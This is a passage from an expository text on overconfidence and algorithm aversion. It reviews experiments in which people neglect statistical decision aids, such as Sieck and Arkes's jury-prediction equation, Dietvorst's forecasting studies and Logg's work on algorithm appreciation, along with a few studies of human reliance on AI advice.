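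Kahneman and Tversky also showed that people pay little attention to how well information predicts an outcome. They asked three groups to predict the grade averages of ten imaginary students, each described by one percentile score. The first group learned that the score was the student's standing in grades, so they only had to convert it to a grade average. The second heard that it came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could score quite differently after a bad night's sleep. The third heard that it came from a test of humour that was only loosely related to grades. The less a score predicts, the closer to average the predictions should be. The standard deviation of the predictions was .91 grade points in the first group, .87 in the second and .69 in the third. People treated the unreliable concentration scores almost as if they were grades, apparently because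 concentration sounds like academic ability. They discounted the humour scores, but not enough.

People also tend to be most confident in extreme predictions. They are surest when they predict outstanding success, and surer of utter failure than of a middling result. Extreme predictions are also the most likely to be badly wrong, because people adjust them too little towards the average.

Kahneman felt this confidence himself in the 1950s, when he helped choose candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. His New York Times essay *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* describes one of the exercises. Assessors watched eight candidates, who were strangers and wore numbered tags instead of badges of rank, try to solve a problem together on an obstacle field. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), such tests and interviews gave Kahneman a powerful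 sense of knowing each candidate. Reports from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but this did not weaken his conviction about the next candidate.

The 1973 paper reports that experienced assessors on the same institution's selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. The assessors knew of research showing that such predictions correlated only about .20 to .40 with actual results, but they did not apply it to individual candidates. If an assessor's predictions correlate .30 with the grades, they should be spread only 30% as widely as the grades. Instead, the assessors predicted the top two grades exactly as often as the school awarded them, and the only notable difference from the actual grades was that they predicted failure too rarely.

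### What confidence does to the next piece of evidence

The illusion matters more because people don't readily revise their conclusions as new facts come in. A conclusion affects how people treat those facts even while they are still forming it. When one option is ahead, they read new information as more favourable to that option than it is, which researchers call predecisional distortion.

In one experiment, 142 MBA students in the United States played a marketing executive deciding whether to advertise an oat bran cereal as lowering cholesterol. The researchers wrote four paragraphs of evidence and tested drafts on more than 500 other people until each paragraph, read on its own, struck readers as roughly neutral. After reading each paragraph, the students rated how strongly it favoured the campaign, from 1 to 9, named the option that seemed better so far, and gave their certainty that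 they would launch. Students whose ratings moved further towards one option also became more certain of that option, with a correlation of .28 between the two trends. The students didn't seem to notice. When the researchers asked 53 of them how biased they had been, their answers were unrelated to how far their confidence had moved.

A correlation of .28 is modest, and every student read the paragraphs in the same order, so the order might have affected both measures. Other researchers have manipulated the order on purpose. They got people to choose an option they had earlier judged inferior by presenting a point in its favour first, and the people who chose it were as confident as those who chose the better option. The first strong item in Tom's file can therefore affect how a hiring manager reads everything after it. Researchers have also found, to their surprise, that people in a good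 mood distort information more. That fits the idea that a pleasant feeling can mislead a judge, though a good mood is not the same as the satisfaction of completing a judgment.

In *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), Valerie Thompson and her colleagues studied how the feeling that an answer is right affects how long people go on thinking. In four experiments, about 300 people answered logic and probability problems twice. They gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked before answering again. When the first answer felt right, people spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. How right it felt depended on how easily it had come to mind, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. This "feeling of rightness" is the closest that laboratory research comes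 to the signal of judgment completion, because both are feelings that help determine when a person stops thinking.

Confidence also weakens the effect of later evidence against a choice. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), Max Rollwage, Stephen Fleming and their colleagues showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting left or right. People chose, rated their confidence, saw more dots and chose again. After a high-confidence choice, recordings of the magnetic fields produced by brain activity showed stronger processing of new evidence that agreed with the choice and almost no processing of evidence against it.

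People who feel sure can reasonably spend less time checking if they are usually right, which would explain some of this behavior. Confidence normally rises with accuracy when people judge the direction of dots, and an answer that comes easily to an everyday problem is often correct. The habit becomes harmful when confidence no longer matches accuracy, as with Oskamp's judges by the fourth part of the file.

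These experiments suggest one way that resistance to decision rules could arise, though they are not evidence about such resistance because none of them offered anyone a rule. If a manager has settled on Ines and a formula ranks Tom above her, the ranking is contrary evidence, and it comes when the manager is least likely to give such evidence its full weight. This would happen even if the manager had no wish to protect the pleasure of judging.

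### When the feeling is worth trusting

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, and he expected to disagree with Kahneman when they began collaborating. Their joint paper is subtitled *A Failure to Disagree*.

Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting companies. Under pressure, they usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and used it unless they saw a problem. Klein had expected them to compare two. They could work this way because more than ten years of real and simulated fires had taught them what a spreading fire or a failing building looks like. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, and at first could not say how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular cases and listed the signs they were using. Some of these signs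 were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and used them to train newcomers.

Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The situation must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities through practice and prompt feedback. A baby with an infection shows recognisable signs, and a nurse who suspects one soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who chooses chief executives makes few choices and learns the results years later, mixed up with everything else that happened to the company.

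They also agree that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. The nurse and the young Kahneman both felt that they knew, but only the nurse did. An outsider, or the person making the judgment, therefore has to ask where the confidence came from and how accurate that person's past judgments have been. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that intuition fails. A nurse can still act on a strong feeling, and a hospital has a reason to check how often such feelings have been right.

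The evidence in favour of expert judgment has gaps too. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by their colleagues' opinions because nobody has kept a numerical score of their performance. A fire commander may deserve an excellent reputation, but the reputation doesn't show how often the commander's first idea was the best one, or how well a checklist would have done.

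Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service all get regular feedback, and Plous reports that they show little or no overconfidence. The forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Doctors diagnosing pneumonia, in contrast, gave probabilities well above how often patients had it.

Lack of feedback doesn't easily explain the overconfidence of Slovic's handicappers, because a horse race gives a clear result within minutes. They may have learned from those results only how often they picked winners, and with five facts their confidence was about right. But they couldn't learn from a race whether the thirty-fifth fact on the card had helped.

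### Lowering confidence that people have not earned

Telling people about the problem does little to correct it. Kahneman and Tversky note that the illusion of validity often persists even when people recognise it, as it did for the army assessors. In another of the 1977 experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people heard a twenty-minute lecture on what odds mean and still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on answers that were right about 4 times out of 5. Urging people to work harder has not reduced predecisional distortion either.

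Specific exercises work better. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns* that people are overconfident partly because they consider the evidence they have and neglect what is missing. In their first study, 134 students answered two-choice general knowledge questions and listed reasons for their confidence. Students whose reasons focused more on what they didn't know were less overconfident. Unsure people may simply mention their ignorance more, so the researchers ran two experiments to test whether thinking about the unknown lowers confidence.

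In the first, 254 students each answered eight questions with four possible answers and could earn cash for good performance. One group answered and gave their confidence. Another group first wrote down two things they didn't know that would have helped, such as what kind of car a certain model is. A third group wrote down two reasons why one of the answers they had rejected might be right, an older technique called considering the alternative.

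| Group | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| List two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns made people less confident. Considering the alternative didn't change their confidence but helped them answer correctly more often, presumably because some of them saw that the answer they had rejected was better. A firm that wants its managers to choose better, not just doubt themselves, might therefore prefer the older technique of considering the alternative, although it didn't raise accuracy in the next experiment.

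That experiment had 250 participants and drew its questions at random from a very large set, so the researchers could not have picked unusually tricky ones. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, and considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. Listing unknowns worked mainly on topics where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food, where overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. It had no significant effect on topics where people had been well calibrated or underconfident. If this contrast between the two kinds of topic is real, listing unknowns doesn't simply lower confidence on every topic, but the evidence for the contrast was borderline.

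Walters and colleagues acknowledge that people can list only the gaps they recognise. A reader of Gambardi's file could note that it contains nothing from his former deputies, but might never think to ask about something else that decides his future. The questions in these experiments also had answers that someone could look up, whereas much of what matters in a prediction about a person can't be known in advance. Listing gaps won't remove this objective ignorance, though it may remind the judge that it is there.

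Disagreement between people also helps. When researchers gave group members opposite preferences at the start, distortion and confidence stayed low until the group reached a consensus, then rose quickly with each new piece of information. Individuals whom researchers had put in the habit of arguing against claims distorted the evidence less than others, but their confidence still rose as they went along.

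Lower confidence is useful in itself, since a doubtful manager may look for more evidence or ask a colleague. But that manager won't necessarily use a formula. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) examined whether overconfidence is one reason people don't use good formulas.

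## A jury-selection task and the neglect of a helpful formula

Arkes had seen signs of such a link almost twenty years earlier. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, quizzed people on the rules of baseball and then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. For each player, they saw the batting average, home runs, runs batted in and the team's place in the standings. The researchers told them that they would be right about 75% of the time if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest. People who did well on the quiz relied on this rule less than those who did badly, and so picked fewer winners, but they were more confident in their picks.

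It is hard to do better than the rule by intuition. Someone who ignores it for one year and picks one of the other two players at random cuts the chance of being right from 75% to 12.5%. Sieck and Arkes recount that in the 1986 research, people who were more motivated to do well used the rule less. Arkes and his co-authors also suggested that feedback after every answer can do harm. People tend to change strategy after a wrong answer, and because even the best available strategy is wrong one time in four, they may be abandoning it.

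In 1996 the accounting researcher Stacey Whitecotton found a similar pattern among professional financial analysts forecasting company earnings. After a couple of practice trials she asked them how confident they were, and the more confident ones then relied less on a decision aid. But neither study shows that confidence causes the neglect. Knowledgeable baseball fans might avoid the rule out of pride in knowing the game, and their confidence might only accompany that pride. To find out, researchers have to change people's confidence and see whether their use of the rule changes too.

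### Predicting what jurors think

Sieck and Arkes tried to do this in three experiments. Participants played a new attorney whose supervisor was testing how well they could read prospective jurors and might fire them if they did badly. For each juror, they saw five facts: age, political party, whether the person drank alcohol, how often the person attended religious services, and how wrong the person considered premarital sex. They then judged whether the juror would let a terminally ill patient end his or her own life, and gave the chance that they were right, from 50% to 100%. The jurors were real respondents to the 1993 U.S. General Social Survey.

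The researchers built an equation from 286 of the respondents and drew the jurors from 184 others. It first computes a score

*Y* = 0.31 − 0.02*A* − 0.26*P* − 0.37*C* + 0.21*R* + 0.63*S* + 0.30*PC* − 0.27*CR*

and then turns the score into a probability that the juror said yes:

*p* = e^*Y*/(1 + e^*Y*).

*A* is age in years, and *P* is party affiliation, from 0 (strong Democrat) to 6 (strong Republican). *C* is 1 for drinkers and 2 for abstainers. *R* is attendance at religious services, from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week), and *S* is attitude to premarital sex, from 1 (always wrong) to 4 (not wrong at all). A 40-year-old political independent (*P* = 3) who drinks, seldom attends services (*R* = 2) and sees nothing wrong with premarital sex scores 1.66, which gives a predicted 84% probability of a yes.

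Participants didn't have to do this arithmetic. They could click a button to see the equation's prediction for a juror and the probability that it was right. They were free to follow the prediction, ignore it or do something in between. Sieck and Arkes told them that the equation had been right 77% of the time for the people used to build it, and that it might do slightly worse with new people. It was right for 74% of the 184 jurors. Answering yes every time would have been right for 60% of them, and using only the juror's attitude to premarital sex would have been right for 70%.

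### Practice with the right answers

In the first experiment, 114 psychology students judged 120 jurors, took a short break, and judged 60 more. Half of the students could consult the equation. Half learned each juror's real answer during the first 120 judgments, but nobody did during the last 60. The results come from those last 60 judgments.

Students without the equation were right 61 or 62% of the time, barely better than if they had answered yes to everything, but their average confidence was 75 or 76%. Students who could consult the equation were right 65% of the time. They would have done much better by always following it, but they looked at it for only 43% of the jurors if they had received no feedback and 30% if they had, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback also did not lower their confidence in the last 60 judgments.

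This result may seem odd, because bridge experts and weather forecasters, who get regular feedback, are well calibrated. Sieck and Arkes discuss one explanation from Einhorn and Hogarth, who argued in 1978 that confidence depends mainly on how often people see themselves succeed. Someone who is right about 62% of the time sees more successes than failures, even though saying yes to everybody would have produced most of those successes.

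After the last juror, Sieck and Arkes asked the students to think of the cases where their answer had differed from the equation's. The instructions pointed out that one side had to be right in each of these cases, since there were only two possible answers. Students who had received no feedback estimated that they had been right in 61% of these cases, but the true figure was 24%. Students who had received feedback estimated 49%, but the true figure was 25%.

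The figures closely fit Grove and Meehl's argument about overrides. The students with access to the equation agreed with it on 80 of every 100 jurors. On the other 20, the students were right about 5 and the equation about 15, which accounts for a ten-point gap in accuracy. Not all of these disagreements were deliberate overrides, since the students often hadn't looked at the equation's answer. One who did look said, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling."

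Some students may have cared too little to look, since they were only earning course credit. But copying the equation's answers would have taken less effort than reading the profiles, and the baseball research had linked greater motivation to less use of the rule. The researchers still paid participants in the second experiment.

### Watching one's own record

In the second experiment, 148 students and university employees received $10 each. They all had access to the equation and learned the right answers during the first 120 judgments. Sieck and Arkes also added two kinds of feedback. One group had to stop after every 40 jurors and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Before the last 60 jurors, another group saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their percentage of correct answers. Separate graphs covered all of the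 first 120 jurors, the cases where they had agreed with the equation, and the cases where they had disagreed with it. A third group got both treatments, and a fourth got neither.

Neither treatment lowered overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people may have dismissed the graphs by telling themselves that the first set of jurors had been unusually tricky, or that their own judgment couldn't be that bad.

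The regular pauses did lead people to look at the equation more often, even though the pauses had stopped by the last 60 jurors. These participants weren't less confident at the end of the first stage, so lower confidence probably doesn't explain why they looked more often. Keeping track of disagreements with the equation had made them consult it often, and Sieck and Arkes think they may have grown used to it. If so, familiarity can increase people's use of a formula without making them less confident.

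### Feedback that people could not skip over

In the third experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors without the equation and without learning the answers. Half of them then saw the graph of their confidence and accuracy, and had to type in from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, and the direction and amount by which they should adjust their confidence. They could go back to the graph, but the computer wouldn't let them continue until every entry was right. Sieck and Arkes then offered all 75 students the equation for another 60 jurors.

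The questions led students to use the equation more. Students who had answered them looked at it for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% in the other group. Their answers matched it 87% of the time, compared with 78%, and were right more often. The table shows the results for everyone in the three experiments who had access to the equation.

| Experiment and feedback | Looked at equation | Correct | Confidence | Overconfidence |
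|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 43% | 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| 1. Right answers | 30% | 65% | 76% | 11 points |
| 2. Right answers | 29% | 67% | 74% | 7 points |
| 2. Right answers and graphs | 26% | 67% | 73% | 6 points |
| 2. Right answers and pauses | 39% | 67% | 75% | 8 points |
| 2. Right answers, graphs and pauses | 48% | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
| 3. None | 48% | 64% | 74% | 10 points |
| 3. Graph and questions | 68% | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

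### Whether confidence causes the neglect

In the last two rows, overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6, but average confidence was 74% in both groups. Overconfidence fell only because accuracy rose, and accuracy rose because people used the equation. So in this experiment, lower overconfidence was a result of using the equation and can't have been the reason people used it.

Sieck and Arkes had expected this. The equation's answers came with probabilities that averaged about 75%. People who read them would tend to report similar figures, which would hide any earlier drop in confidence. So they ran a small separate check in which nobody saw the equation. There, the graph and questions lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and left accuracy about the same.

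The evidence that lower confidence raises use of the equation therefore combines results from two groups. The same treatment lowered confidence by a few points in one group and raised use of the equation in the other. The drop in confidence was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction. Students who had just spent several minutes confirming that they were too sure of themselves might also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to use the equation. Still, because students were randomly assigned, something in the treatment caused the extra use. It can't have been familiarity with the equation, because these students had not yet seen it.

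In the first experiment, students who thought better of statistics also looked at the equation more often, with a correlation of .54. In the second, the correlation was .29 among participants who didn't have to pause and about zero among those who did. The correlations in the third experiment were positive but could have been due to chance. One participant gave a reason for not using the equation that had little to do with accuracy: "I did not want it to influence my decisions too much."

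Research on factory automation offers a simple account of the choice. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the pumps by hand or switch to automatic control. People generally used automatic control when their trust in it was higher than their confidence in their own manual control, and worked by hand when it was lower. Individuals also tended to favour one or the other.

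The students' neglect of the jury equation seems less strange given how accurate they thought they were. Without the equation, they thought they were right about 76% of the time, and the equation's advertised accuracy was 77%, so they expected to gain almost nothing by using it. In the earlier algebra, where a correct answer is worth *V* and the satisfaction of judging is worth *s*, they would refuse the equation whenever *s* was greater than .01*V*. Even the trouble of clicking a button could outweigh so small a gain. After seeing the graph, a student who accepted that his or her own accuracy was about 60% would expect a gain of about .17*V*, which is much harder to turn down.

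So the study supports the second prediction, but it fits overconfidence as well as the theory in *Noise*. Nobody measured how satisfying the judgments felt. The students changed their behaviour after learning something about their accuracy, as people would if mistaken beliefs were the main obstacle. Yet even those who had worked through the questions didn't look at the equation for 32% of the jurors. When they disagreed with it, they estimated afterwards that they had been right 54% of the time, but the true figure was 20%.

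### Confidence or the excess of confidence

Researchers often measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, as Sieck and Arkes did. Andrew Parker and Eric Stone pointed out in 2014 that this can mislead researchers about the effects of confidence. Suppose that people who know less about a subject use a formula more, and that confidence plays no part. These people will also tend to have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence will correlate with using the formula. Parker and Stone recommended comparing confidence among people of equal accuracy, and called the confidence that accuracy does not explain "unjustified confidence".

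*Thinking without knowing* applies this method to people's knowledge of blackjack strategy. Its 118 participants were right 62% of the time but were 80% confident on average, and all but four were overconfident. Confidence and knowledge correlated only .30, so people with the same knowledge could differ widely in how sure they were. Sieck and Arkes did not analyse their data in this way. Their third experiment avoids part of the problem because it assigned the graph at random, so the two groups should have been equally good at judging jurors beforehand.

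People can't see their own accuracy, so their decision to use the equation can depend only on how sure they feel. Suppose one attorney is 80% sure on average and right 80% of the time, while another is 80% sure and right 60% of the time. Both will turn down an equation that is right 77% of the time. The first is correct to do so, but the second loses 17 correct answers in every 100. A third attorney who is 60% sure and right 45% of the time is badly overconfident but will gladly use the equation. The amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy determines how many correct answers people lose when they refuse the equation. Sieck and Arkes similarly call it reasonable to rely on one's own judgment if one's confidence in it is justified.

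### Auditors and ankle X-rays

Outside the laboratory, professionals often leave good decision aids unused. Sieck and Arkes cite a study by the accounting researcher Robert Ashton, *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (1990), in which auditors could rate bonds with an equation that combined three financial ratios. Only 2 of the 91 auditors used it consistently, a strict standard that excludes anyone who departed from the equation for just a few bonds. Sieck and Arkes suggest that auditors may see rating bonds as part of their professional duty, and may feel they would be neglecting it by leaving the work to an equation.

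Their most striking medical example is a formula that predicts acute heart disease from seven facts about a patient. Corey and Merenstein (1987) developed it because American hospitals were admitting about 250,000 people without heart disease to coronary care units each year. Doctors in one emergency room had to use the formula during the study. When its use became optional, doctors there used it for 2.8% of patients.

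They also cite a survey by Ian Graham and colleagues, published in 2001, of how doctors in five countries used the Ottawa ankle rule. This short checklist identifies patients with ankle injuries who don't need an X-ray. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, put its sensitivity at 99.4%, so it picks out nearly every patient who has a fracture. In the United States, 96% of emergency physicians knew of the rule, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. In Britain, 91% knew of it and 73% used it that often. Across three Canadian studies, the median for regular use was 82%.

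Overconfidence is a poor explanation for these differences. The rule was the same everywhere, and American doctors seem unlikely to have been so much surer of their judgment than British and Canadian ones. A doctor who disregards the ankle rule will often order an X-ray that the patient doesn't need, which looks more like caution than overconfidence. The doctors in Graham's survey gave practical reasons: 17% thought that using such rules would make a lawsuit more likely, 15% found them too simple, and 13% found them too rigid. Unnecessary admissions to coronary care may come from the same caution. The auditors are more like the students with the jury equation, because rating a bond by judgment offers no obvious protection against mistakes.

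The ankle rule is also a problem for the fifth prediction, that resistance fades as an algorithm nears perfect accuracy. The rule almost never misses a fracture, yet two-thirds of the American doctors didn't use it regularly. It isn't perfect, though, because some of the patients it sends for an X-ray have no fracture.

### Advice from AI systems

Studies with AI systems have found a similar connection. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju gave 249 people reasoning problems and advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little and did worse than they could have. A tutorial helped them judge their ability better and use the advice more appropriately. But it risked making things worse for people who had underestimated themselves, so a hospital or firm that wanted to copy the jury experiment's feedback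 would do well to find out first who is overconfident.

In the jury experiment, people's stated confidence also drifted towards the equation's. Jingshu Li, Yitian Yang and colleagues reported a similar effect in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). People working with an AI system became more or less sure of themselves in line with the confidence it displayed, and the change could last after they stopped using it. Telling them straight away whether each decision was correct reduced the effect. The drift is harmless if the displayed confidence is accurate. Designers show confidence scores to help people decide how far to trust a system, but Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that few researchers have compared well-calibrated scores with badly calibrated ones.

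Self-confidence can also protect people from relying too much on a tool. Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and those who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. These are self-reports, and they can't show whether the confidence or the critical thinking came first. But they point to a risk of deferring too much, which Sieck and Arkes's students hardly faced. The jury equation was so much better than the students that nearly any increase in its use would help them. Someone who is as accurate as the AI overall, but right about different problems, gives up some correct answers by always deferring to it.

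Sieck and Arkes doubted that lowering people's confidence was the most practical remedy, since two of their three attempts had failed. They thought it might be easier to raise people's confidence in the equation, for example by having them write an explanation of why it is useful. This would increase trust in the machine, the other half of Lee and Moray's comparison. That trust has to last through the equation's mistakes, and an equation that is right 74% of the time is wrong about roughly one juror in four.

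## Forecasters who saw an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) claim that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. They introduce this claim with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives late. Most drivers have done this and shrugged it off, but many would hesitate to use a navigation app again if it had suggested the detour.

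In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers for an MBA programme. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as a test score and an interview rating, and forecast how the applicant had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. Success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups for a practice stage with 15 applicants:

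- One group made forecasts and saw the true results.
- One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results.
- One group made forecasts, and saw their own, the model's and the true results.
- One group skipped the practice stage.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile. The choice applied to all ten.

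The model's forecasts in the MBA task were more accurate than people's, correlating .53 with the real results compared with .16. The model would put roughly 68 of 100 pairs of applicants in the right order and people 55, while guessing would get about 50. But anyone who watched the model still saw it make many large errors. It missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for people, and in the paid stage it would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10.

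Two other experiments used a task that gave the model a bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers in 2011, using five facts about each state, such as its population rank. The model's estimates were off by about 4 ranks and the participants' by about 8. In another experiment, participants did the MBA task but chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier.

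In all four of these experiments, people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83% of those who watched both forecasters, across all five studies, saw the model do better. The table shows estimates of how much lower the share choosing the model was among people who had watched both forecasters than among people who had never seen the model perform. The estimates come from the paper's test statistics and assume that half of the people compared chose the model. If the true share was higher or lower, the differences were slightly smaller.

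| Task | Alternative to the model | People's extra error | Estimated fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | Own forecasts | 15% | 41 points |
| MBA students | A stranger's forecasts | 15% | 24 points |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 97% | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | Own forecasts | 90% | 16 points |

The fall was smaller in the airline task, where the model's advantage was larger. This fits the fifth prediction, that resistance fades as an algorithm nears perfect accuracy. But the size of the advantage may not be the reason, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The airline participants were online workers who bet on a single forecast, while the MBA participants were mostly people in their early twenties who came to a laboratory and bet on ten. The effect in the airline task was also less certain, because in the first version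 it was no longer statistically significant among people who had seen the model win. Dietvorst and his co-authors ran the second version, with more than 1,000 people, because they had seen weaker results in some earlier studies.

### Confidence in the model and in people

After making their choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). These are the averages from the first experiment.

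| What people saw in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point. Seeing their own, larger errors lowered their confidence in themselves by about a fifth of a point, a drop that could be due to chance. In all four experiments that compared the groups, confidence in the model fell significantly after people saw it perform, but confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly only when that forecaster was a stranger.

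Lower confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the move away from it, but changes in confidence in the human did not. In the jury task, by contrast, Sieck and Arkes concentrated on people's excessive confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues also found evidence that self-confidence matters. In one experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters perform, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to earn money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts than the others were (3.20 compared with 2.67) and about equally confident in the model, and they chose the model less often. This supports the second prediction, that more confident people use a rule less.

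Many participants had equal confidence in the model and the human. Most of these participants bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Most people bet on the model only when they had more confidence in it than in the human.

### Why people forgive a person more readily

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, and Jared Gaffe call this pattern asymmetrical forgiveness, meaning that people react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a person's. They add that people sometimes have little choice but to forgive a human. For example, a patient whose doctor got one diagnosis wrong still needs a doctor for the next illness.

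Forgiving people more readily than models would make sense if people learned from their mistakes and models did not. Participants in the MBA task rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and rated the model better at weighing information consistently. But there was little sign of improvement. In the first experiment, people who practised with feedback were off by 26.7 percentiles on average in the practice stage, and all participants together were off by 26.6 in the paid stage.

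Another possibility is that people expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. Participants who had seen the model perform expected it to get about 15 right, so they were justified in lowering their expectations but still expected too much. People's expectations of themselves fell by about the same proportion, as those who had seen their own results expected to get about 8 right. The double standard therefore appears in the confidence ratings and the bets, but not in every measure.

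Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect doesn't fully explain why people chose it less often after seeing it perform. Even after seeing its errors, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among participants in the larger airline experiment who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

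An algorithm that makes no visible mistakes can become very popular. In 2012, the statistician Nate Silver's model predicted the winner of the US presidential election in all 50 states, and journalists called it a triumph for data. Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that this enthusiasm would extend to visibly imperfect algorithms. The episode fits the fifth prediction, but it is only one case, and most people who praised Silver had no forecast of their own to give up.

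The experiments don't fit well with the idea that people refuse rules to keep the pleasure of judging. Participants chose a method before they saw the ten applicants they would be paid to forecast, and then forecast all ten themselves either way. Choosing the model changed whose forecasts determined their pay, but it didn't stop them judging. People also became less willing to choose the model even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, which could not give them the satisfaction of completing a judgment. They did seem more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, but that comparison is between two separate experiments.

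### The same advice under two labels

Other researchers found that people can prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only what they said about its source. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. To measure it, they asked people for an estimate, showed them the advice, asked again, and calculated

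weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 183 pounds, reads advice that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 174. The weight of advice is (174 − 183)/(163 − 183) = −9/−20, or .45. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph and then received advice. The advice was 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their own estimate to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people.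 Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore move to 174 with the algorithm's advice and to 177 with the people's.

People also gave the algorithm more weight than human advice when they forecast how songs would rank on the Billboard chart (.37 compared with .21) and how attractive one person would find another (.38 compared with .26). In another experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose to hear from the algorithm rather than from another participant. Logg and her co-authors asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 14 points more weight, but people gave the algorithm about 11 points more.

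People can rely on an algorithm more than on a stranger and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, some of the 671 participants heard that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others heard that an algorithm had based it on 314 people's estimates. If everyone's guesses have the same typical error and the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the average of *n* other guesses is *n*/(*n* + 1), because one's own guess is one more guess in the pool. That gives .50 for one adviser and .997 for 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of .24 and the algorithm's .34, so they fell much further short of the best weight with the algorithm.

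### Experts, and people's own estimates

People are less likely to choose an algorithm over their own estimate than over someone else's. Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst's airline task, described the model, and asked 403 people to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. Participants rated their confidence at 3.76 out of 5 in the model, 2.86 in themselves and 2.53 in another participant.

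Participants made this choice before they had seen which state they would be ranking, so they had no judgment of their own to defend yet. The 22-point difference may come from overconfidence, since people thought they would do better than a stranger, or from wanting control. This result doesn't test the third prediction, that resistance is stronger once people have formed their own judgment. Testing that would require offering the same choice to some people before they made an estimate and to others afterwards.

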